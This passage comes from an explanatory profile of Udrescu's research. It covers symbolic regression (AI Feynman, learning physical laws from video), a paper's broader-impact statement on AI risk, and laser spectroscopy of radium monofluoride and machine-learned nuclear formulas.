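| Quartic oscillator | −0.0000073(x² + y²)x | −0.0000073(x² + y²)y |

These are the laws that Udrescu and Tegmark used to make the videos, apart from a small error in the coefficient of the last one. (Gravity has the same value along both axes because it acts diagonally to them.) The coordinates also came out correctly when Udrescu and Tegmark warped the images of the rocket in a magnetic field, and when they added up to ten smaller rockets as distractions.

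All of this work used simulated video with one object to follow. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, group the method with others that face a circular problem, in which it is hard to find good coordinates without knowing the law, and vice versa. Their system uses several copies of a language model, GPT-4o, in different roles. It feeds each candidate equation back into the search for coordinates, and it recovered gravitational laws from real footage. They did not run Udrescu and Tegmark's program for comparison, so it is unknown how much better theirs is.

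### Intelligible intelligence

In the pregression paper, Udrescu and Tegmark describe their aim as "intelligible intelligence", meaning learning a model simple enough for its user to understand. They argue that people can trust a model more if they know how it works, which matters most when AI systems make decisions that affect people's lives. They add that simple models such as the laws of physics tend to predict better in new situations and over long periods, and note that spacecraft navigators use Newton's law of gravitation rather than a neural network's approximation of it.

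Results from 2026 partly support the second reason. Li and colleagues trained several programs on the first 200 steps of five simulated motions and tested how well they predicted the next 1,000. The equations from their own system explained at least 98% of the variation in every case. Latent-ODE, a neural network that gives no equation, explained less than 5%. Li and colleagues' system also had a ready-made tool for tracking objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using equations.

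A formula can also do worse than a network if it is wrong. In another of their tests, on a simulated pattern-forming system, an older equation-finding program stayed accurate for 54 steps, while a black-box network stayed accurate for about 116. Newton's law has an advantage over a network because it is nearly right as well as short.

### The impact statement

AI Feynman 2.0 ends with a page on broader impact, which contains its authors' clearest views on AI risk. NeurIPS asked for such statements in 2020, so the page is little evidence of how much the subject mattered to them, though they did choose which risks to discuss.

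Udrescu and colleagues write that symbolic regression might put some people who build numerical models out of work, but they expect most of them to end up with better models. They also think formulas would make unacceptable bias in a model easier to notice, since anyone can inspect the calculation.

They then warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. People might rely on a formula outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Researchers might also become lazy and fit formulas without working out the underlying theory. They write that symbolic regression "should inform but not replace traditional scientific discovery".

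The cosine formula for kinetic energy illustrates the danger. At a tenth of the speed of light, it agrees with Einstein's formula to within about 0.3%. But as an object approaches the speed of light, its true kinetic energy grows without limit, while the cosine formula levels off at about 0.85mc². Someone with data only on slow-moving objects could understand the formula and still get a badly wrong answer from it at high speeds. Interpretability lets people see what a formula predicts, but they need theory or more data to know whether the prediction is right.

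The greatest potential risk, according to the statement, is that faster progress in symbolic regression and program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) could hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Udrescu and his colleagues add that "some authors" have argued that humanity can't yet manage AGI safely. They cite *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but don't say outright that they share his view.

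But they say their work might also help research on intelligible AI, and that a powerful future system is "probably safer" if people understand aspects of how it works than if it is a black box. They do not estimate which effect would be larger, and they give no dates or probabilities.

Six people signed the statement, and nothing shows who drafted it. Udrescu was willing to put his name to it as first author, but that is the only evidence of his views on AI risk. He has no known interview, talk or post discussing the subject on his own, and the talks listed in the public record are about radioactive molecules. His views can't be inferred from Tegmark's later positions on AI.

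### From short formulas to large AI systems

Udrescu and colleagues hoped that symbolic regression could make high-impact AI systems more reliable by replacing some black-box networks with formulas. Their methods would be very hard to apply to a large model, because with n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible groups of variables to test. Twenty inputs give more than a million groups, and a language model may take in thousands of words at once. Because the number grows so quickly, AI Feynman 2.0 only tests groups of up to three variables.

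Reducing the number of variables doesn't always help. In one failed test, the program correctly separated a formula into a part with α and a part with β, but the α part was a long product of powers, exponentials, sines and cosines. With only one variable left, the program couldn't separate that part any further, and brute force was too slow.

The pregression program handles thousands of inputs by compressing them first. This works because a rocket's position can be described by two numbers, but there is no reason to expect that a language model's behaviour can be described so simply. The compression also leaves much of the system unreadable. Anyone can read the law of motion, but the networks that convert between images and coordinates are still black boxes. When Udrescu and Tegmark warped their video, the law stayed simple because those networks had learned to undo the warping.

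Even when AI Feynman succeeds, it doesn't explain how its neural network works. The program uses the network as a stand-in for the unknown function, and the finished formula describes the data. A formula that matched a large model's answers in testing could also miss something the model does only in untested situations. The impact statement describes the same extrapolation problem in science.

Li and colleagues' system uses AI differently than Udrescu and colleagues had in mind. GPT-4o helps find the equation, and a scientist can then check it against new measurements without knowing how GPT-4o arrived at it. This makes the result easier to trust, but it doesn't make GPT-4o easier to understand. The system also gives little support to the worry that symbolic regression would speed up the arrival of AGI, since here a general-purpose AI system is speeding up symbolic regression.

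## What was the doctoral research, and where did machine learning enter it?

Udrescu's doctoral experiments used molecules to study the atomic nuclei inside them. An electron in a molecule spends a small part of its time inside a nucleus, so its energy depends slightly on the nucleus's size, shape and magnetism. Lasers can measure that energy precisely enough to test theories of the nucleus. Machine learning came in later, first to correct laser measurements on fast atoms and then to find formulas for nuclear properties.

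### Molecules as probes of the nucleus

The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, is the only known force that violates parity, meaning that it acts differently in a mirror-image version of the same situation. Its effects reach at most a few parts in 10¹³ of an electron's energy, according to Udrescu, Belley and colleagues (2026) in *Probing the electroweak structure of nuclei with rare atoms and molecules*. CP violation breaks the symmetry that combines mirror reflection with swapping matter for antimatter, and its effects should be over a thousand times smaller still. Physicists look for them because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, can't explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

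(This 2026 review also updates the record of Udrescu's career. His addresses on it are Johns Hopkins University and Princeton University, with no job title.)

Molecules can amplify these effects because they rotate. The weak force mixes states of opposite parity, and the mixing grows as the energy gap between them shrinks. In an atom the gap is usually about 1 electronvolt (eV). In a molecule, neighbouring rotational levels have opposite parity, and their energies are roughly

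E = BN(N + 1)

where N = 0, 1, 2, … counts units of rotation. For RaF, B is about 0.192 cm⁻¹, in the units that spectroscopists use for energy. The gap between the two lowest levels is therefore 2B, or about 0.00005 eV, which makes the mixing roughly 20,000 times stronger than across a gap of 1 eV.

Radium should amplify the effects further, because some of its isotopes have pear-shaped nuclei. Wilkins and colleagues estimate that the effects are more than a thousand times larger in radium-225 than in stable isotopes of other elements. But radium has no stable isotopes, and half of any sample of radium-225 decays in 15 days. Less than a nanogram in total is available for an experiment, according to Physics World.

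### Making RaF and reading its spectrum

Garcia Ruiz and colleagues described the first laser measurements of RaF in *Spectroscopy of short-lived radioactive molecules* (2020). Those measurements and Udrescu's experiments both took place at ISOLDE, a CERN facility that produces radioactive isotopes.

An accelerator fires protons at a uranium carbide target heated to more than 2,000 kelvin. The collisions turn some of the uranium into lighter elements, including radium. Some of the radium reacts with fluorine from carbon tetrafluoride gas to form RaF. The molecules lose an electron on the hot surfaces, electric fields pull the resulting ions out, and a magnet sorts them by mass so that the researchers can study one isotope of radium at a time.

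A trap filled with helium at room temperature cools the ions for up to 20 milliseconds and releases them in bunches. Electric fields then accelerate each bunch to about 30,000 eV, or 150 kilometres per second. The high speed makes the spectrum sharper. If the ions' energies differ by δE, their velocities differ by about

δv = δE / (mv)

where m is the mass of an ion, so the same spread in energy produces a smaller spread in velocity when v is large. The ions then fly through sodium vapour, where many of them pick up an electron and become neutral RaF.

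Three laser pulses travel along the molecules' path. The first, at a wavelength near 753 nanometres, excites a molecule only if the laser's frequency matches the gap between two of the molecule's energy levels. The second raises the excited molecule to a higher state, and the third knocks out an electron. An electric field steers the resulting ion to a detector. The researchers change the first laser's frequency in small steps and count the ions at each step. The peaks in the count reveal the energy levels.

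The second laser also acts as a filter. Hundreds of RaF's spectral lines lie close together, and the first laser can excite several at once. The researchers could tune the second laser to pick out molecules in particular rotational states, even when only about 50 of them arrived each second.

### Nuclear size and laser cooling

In *Isotope Shifts of Radium Monofluoride Molecules*, Udrescu, Brinson and colleagues (2021) compared RaF made with five isotopes of radium. They used an earlier version of the experiment with two lasers and measured how far one transition, at about 13,284 cm⁻¹, shifted with the number of neutrons in the radium nucleus.

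| Radium isotope | Shift relative to radium-226 (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| 223 | 0.269 ± 0.009 |
| 224 | 0.176 ± 0.013 |
| 225 | 0.117 ± 0.046 |
| 228 | −0.184 ± 0.017 |

The largest shift is about one part in 50,000. Plotted against the change in the nucleus's mean square radius, ⟨r²⟩, the shifts fall on a straight line:

δν = F δ⟨r²⟩

The measured slope F was −0.845 ± 0.024 cm⁻¹ per square femtometre (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). Calculations from quantum theory gave −0.80 to −0.83, with an uncertainty of about 10%. The values agree well, but the measured slope also depends on theory, because Udrescu and colleagues obtained the changes in radius by converting older measurements of radium ions with a calculated factor. The experiment therefore tested the description of the electrons near the nucleus and did not provide new values for the radius.

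Peaks in the first RaF spectra were about 60 gigahertz wide, too broad to distinguish individual rotational states. In *Precision spectroscopy and laser-cooling scheme of a radium-containing molecule* (2024), Udrescu, Wilkins and colleagues narrowed the peaks to 150 megahertz, a 400-fold improvement. They measured 92 transitions in RaF containing radium-226 and used them to work out how to cool the molecule with lasers.

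Laser cooling slows a molecule by making it absorb photons travelling towards it. Each photon gives only a tiny push, so the molecule has to absorb and emit light many thousands of times. But it may start to vibrate after emitting a photon, and the laser then no longer matches its energy levels. This is unusually rare in RaF, where 99.6% of decays return the molecule to the state without vibration. With one laser, a molecule would still stop absorbing light after about 250 photons on average. Udrescu and colleagues found that two more lasers, which bring vibrating molecules back into the cycle, would raise the average above 100,000.

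They calculated these probabilities from the measured spectrum and did not cool any molecules. Their scheme also needs a source of colder RaF. *Production and spectroscopy of cold radioactive molecules* (2025) describes such a source, a tabletop apparatus that uses cold gas to bring RaF and two related molecules down to about 4 kelvin, with speeds below 30 metres per second. The molecules had not yet been laser-cooled or trapped.

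### Magnetism inside the nucleus

The radium-226 nucleus has no spin, but radium-225 does and behaves like a small magnet. The interaction between this magnet and the electrons splits RaF's energy levels, an effect called hyperfine structure. Physicists can usually treat the nucleus as a magnetic point, but its magnetism is spread over the protons and neutrons, which slightly changes the force on an electron passing through it. Physicists had seen this change, called the Bohr–Weisskopf effect, in atoms but never in a molecule.

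Wilkins, Udrescu and colleagues detected the effect of the spread of magnetism within the radium nucleus in RaF molecules. Wilkins and Udrescu shared lead authorship of the paper. The team fitted 54 transitions and obtained a hyperfine constant of −0.5445 cm⁻¹, within 0.5% of the calculated value. This constant is the nucleus's magnetic moment multiplied by a factor that depends on the electrons, so they could divide by that factor to get the magnetic moment. When they treated the nucleus as a point, the result was almost 5% off the value from an earlier experiment on radium atoms. When they allowed for the spread of the magnetism, the two values agreed. The resulting change in energy was about a millionth of the energy of the laser photon, according to MIT News.

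Leonid Skripnikov, who later joined the RaF paper as a co-author, had predicted an effect of about 4% in *Nuclear magnetization distribution effect in molecules* (2020). Skripnikov worked out the influence of the nucleus from measurements on radium ions and applied it to RaF. Wilkins and colleagues relied on the same calculation, so their result confirms that the effect carries over from the ion to the molecule but does not map the magnetism inside the nucleus. The size of the effect is uncertain by about 20%. Wilkins and colleagues estimate that calculations two to three times more precise would bring the uncertainty below 10%, enough to distinguish between models of the nucleus.

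The longer-term aim is to find CP violation. Existing limits allow it to change RaF's frequencies by about a thousandth of a hertz. Wilkins and colleagues calculate that an experiment could reach that precision in 15 days with 100 molecules per second, each observed for a tenth of a second. ISOLDE makes about a million RaF molecules per second with radium-225, but they are hot and spread over many states.

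### The Penning-trap experiment

The thesis also describes an experiment to measure parity violation in a single molecular ion, which was unfinished when Udrescu submitted the thesis. The design comes from *Electroweak Nuclear Properties from Single Molecular Ions in a Penning Trap* (Karthein, Udrescu and colleagues, 2023), another paper to which Karthein and Udrescu contributed equally. The experiment targets the weak force between protons and neutrons, which gives a nucleus a small parity-violating magnetic property called the anapole moment. Physicists have measured a nonzero anapole moment in only one nucleus, caesium-133.

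A Penning trap holds ions with a strong magnetic field and a weak electric one. The magnetic field also raises some of the ions' energy levels and lowers others. In silicon monoxide ions containing silicon-29, a field of about 1.5 tesla brings two levels of opposite parity to nearly the same energy. Karthein and colleagues expect the weak force to mix these levels more than a trillion times as strongly as it mixes states in atoms.

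The measurement would start with one ion, cooled to 1 kelvin and prepared in the positive-parity level. A voltage pulse sets it oscillating, so that it feels an alternating electric field for about 5 milliseconds. Both this field and the weak force can move the ion to the negative-parity level. A laser then breaks the molecule apart only if it is in that level, and the trap weighs whatever remains. The researchers would repeat this many times with the first push in each direction and compare the number of changes, S₊ and S₋:

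A = (S₊ − S₋) / (S₊ + S₋)

If the weak force had no effect, the direction of the push would make no difference and A would be zero. Karthein and colleagues predict a large value, about 0.75, but at most about 0.06% of attempts would change the ion's level.

The abstract of Udrescu's thesis mentions calculations and the "status" of this experiment but no measurement, and none seems to have appeared since. *A platform for nuclear symmetry-violation searches with laser-coolable molecules carrying spinful nuclei* (2026) cites the 2023 proposal. The 2026 review by Udrescu and colleagues still lists the disagreement between anapole measurements as an open problem.

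### Correcting the Doppler shift atom by atom

Trapping and cooling ions before a laser measurement takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Nickel-48 has a lifetime of about 2 milliseconds, so most of it would decay in the trap. Without cooling, however, the atoms move at different speeds, and the Doppler effect blurs the spectrum. An atom moving with the laser beam at speed v sees a frequency of about

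ν(1 − v/c)

where ν is the laser's frequency and c is the speed of light. A tin-120 atom with an energy of 1,000 eV moves at about 40 kilometres per second, which shifts the light for one of its transitions by 69 gigahertz. If the atoms' energies vary by 10%, the shifts vary by more than 3 gigahertz.

*Precision Spectroscopy of Fast, Hot Exotic Isotopes* (Udrescu, Torres and Garcia Ruiz, 2023) proposed measuring each atom's energy and correcting its Doppler shift separately. One laser excites the atom and another ionises it between two charged plates. One detector catches the freed electron and records where and when the ionisation happened, and a second records the ion's arrival.

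A simple calculation would turn these positions and times into an energy if the electric field were perfectly uniform, but real plates have edges and are never quite parallel. The proposal therefore uses a neural network, which learns the behaviour of the apparatus from calcium-40. Since physicists know calcium's transition frequency, the laser frequency at which each calcium atom responds gives its energy. Ions with the same charge and starting energy follow the same path whatever their mass, and their flight times differ only by a factor of the square root of the mass ratio. The trained network can therefore be used for other elements.

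The network is a mixture density network with one internal layer of ten units. It outputs a bell curve for each energy, which gives an uncertainty as well as an estimate. In simulations, it reduced the uncertainty for tin from 100 eV to 0.4 eV. That leaves a spread of about 14 megahertz for one atom, and averaging over 100 atoms reduced the error to around 1 megahertz. For nickel-48, the uncertainty fell from 10,000 eV to 77 eV, and it took a million atoms to reach a similar precision. At one detected atom per second, that would take 12 days of continuous measurement.

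Udrescu and colleagues also simulated tilted plates and wrong voltages, and the network still worked because the calcium atoms had passed through the same faulty apparatus. All of these results came from simulation. By September 2024 the work had moved into the laboratory, and the thesis abstract mentions preliminary results from an experiment aimed at nuclei that live for a millisecond or less.

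### Formulas for the nucleus

In *Discovering Nuclear Models from Symbolic Machine Learning*, Munoz, Udrescu and Garcia Ruiz (2024) returned to symbolic regression to look for formulas that people can read, whereas the neural network in the Doppler proposal only has to be accurate. For nuclei with 12 to 50 protons, they fitted the binding energy (the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart completely) and the charge radius (a measure of how far its electric charge extends). They kept 20% of the nuclei for testing.

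Their method, Multi-objective Iterated Symbolic Regression (MISR), builds a formula one term at a time. It ranks the input variables by how informative they are about the target, then evolves a population of candidate formulas from the top-ranked variables. It scores the candidates by the description length of their errors, the measure used in AI Feynman 2.0. For binding energy, it also checks them against related quantities, such as the energy needed to remove one neutron. After choosing a term, it subtracts the term's predictions from the data and repeats the process on the remainder. Munoz and colleagues stopped at ten terms.

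With Z protons, N neutrons, A = N + Z and I = (N − Z)/A, the first term for binding energy in millions of electronvolts (MeV) was

(Z + Z/N − 1.06N/Z) × [I(32.4 − A^(1/3)N/Z) + 16.7]

For calcium-40, Z and N are both 20, so I is zero and the formula gives 19.94 × 16.7 = 333 MeV. The measured value is 342 MeV. (The version in the paper's main text has the wrong sign before the N/Z term in the first bracket and would give 369 MeV. The appendix has the right one.)

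The first term for the charge radius, in femtometres, was

A^(1/3)(0.95 + 1.48/Z) + 0.017(P − Z/N)e^I − I

P depends on how far Z and N are from the "magic numbers" 8, 20, 28, 50 and 82, at which nuclei are especially stable. The factor A^(1/3) is familiar from the old picture of a nucleus as a drop of liquid whose volume is proportional to its number of particles. As far as Munoz and colleagues knew, no earlier formula for the radius had used the exponential e^I.

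They compared their binding energies with those of established models. The liquid-drop formula is the simplest of these, and FRDM refines it. Duflo–Zuker is a computer model with many terms, and UNEDF1 and HFB24 are large quantum calculations.

| Model | Average error in binding energy (MeV) |
|---|---|
| MISR, one term | 5.11 |
| Liquid drop | 3.56 |
| UNEDF1 | 1.88 |
| MISR, ten terms | 0.78 |
| FRDM | 0.67 |
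| Duflo–Zuker | 0.62 |
| HFB24 | 0.55 |

The readable formula is less accurate than the liquid drop model. The accurate one has ten terms and is hard to read; one term contains 1,330 raised to the power A^(1/3), multiplied by a number with 22 zeros after the decimal point. MISR did better on the charge radius. On the test nuclei, its first term had an average error of 0.014 femtometres, against 0.016 for the best of the other models, and using ten terms reduced the error to 0.009. MISR had an advantage in both comparisons because Munoz and colleagues fitted it to this range of nuclei, while the large quantum calculations cover far more of the nuclear chart.

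MISR was most accurate near the magic numbers and Duflo–Zuker was most accurate between them, so Munoz and colleagues combined the two. This reduced the average error to 0.39 MeV, and they used the combined model to estimate how many neutrons a nucleus can hold before it becomes unbound.

Other methods predict nuclear masses, and so binding energies, more accurately. *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.3 MeV for WS4, an established model that Munoz and colleagues did not include. The ten-term formula's root-mean-square error is 0.99 MeV, although for a different set of nuclei. Neural networks that build on existing models are more accurate still, and one had an error of 0.12 MeV on nuclei left out of its training.

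He and colleagues also warn that such tests are often easy, because the omitted nuclei tend to be close to those used to train the program. The warning applies to MISR's test nuclei, which were chosen at random. In a harder test, on elements with more than 50 protons, the first term for the radius still worked well, but the first term for binding energy deviated steadily further from the measurements.

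The formulas are therefore best read as compact descriptions of measured nuclei. A formula would have to predict the properties of nuclei far from the data used to fit it to count as a law, and physicists would also want to derive it from the forces between protons and neutrons. Munoz and colleagues hope to start with the forces instead, using symbolic regression to find formulas for them and then calculating the properties of nuclei.
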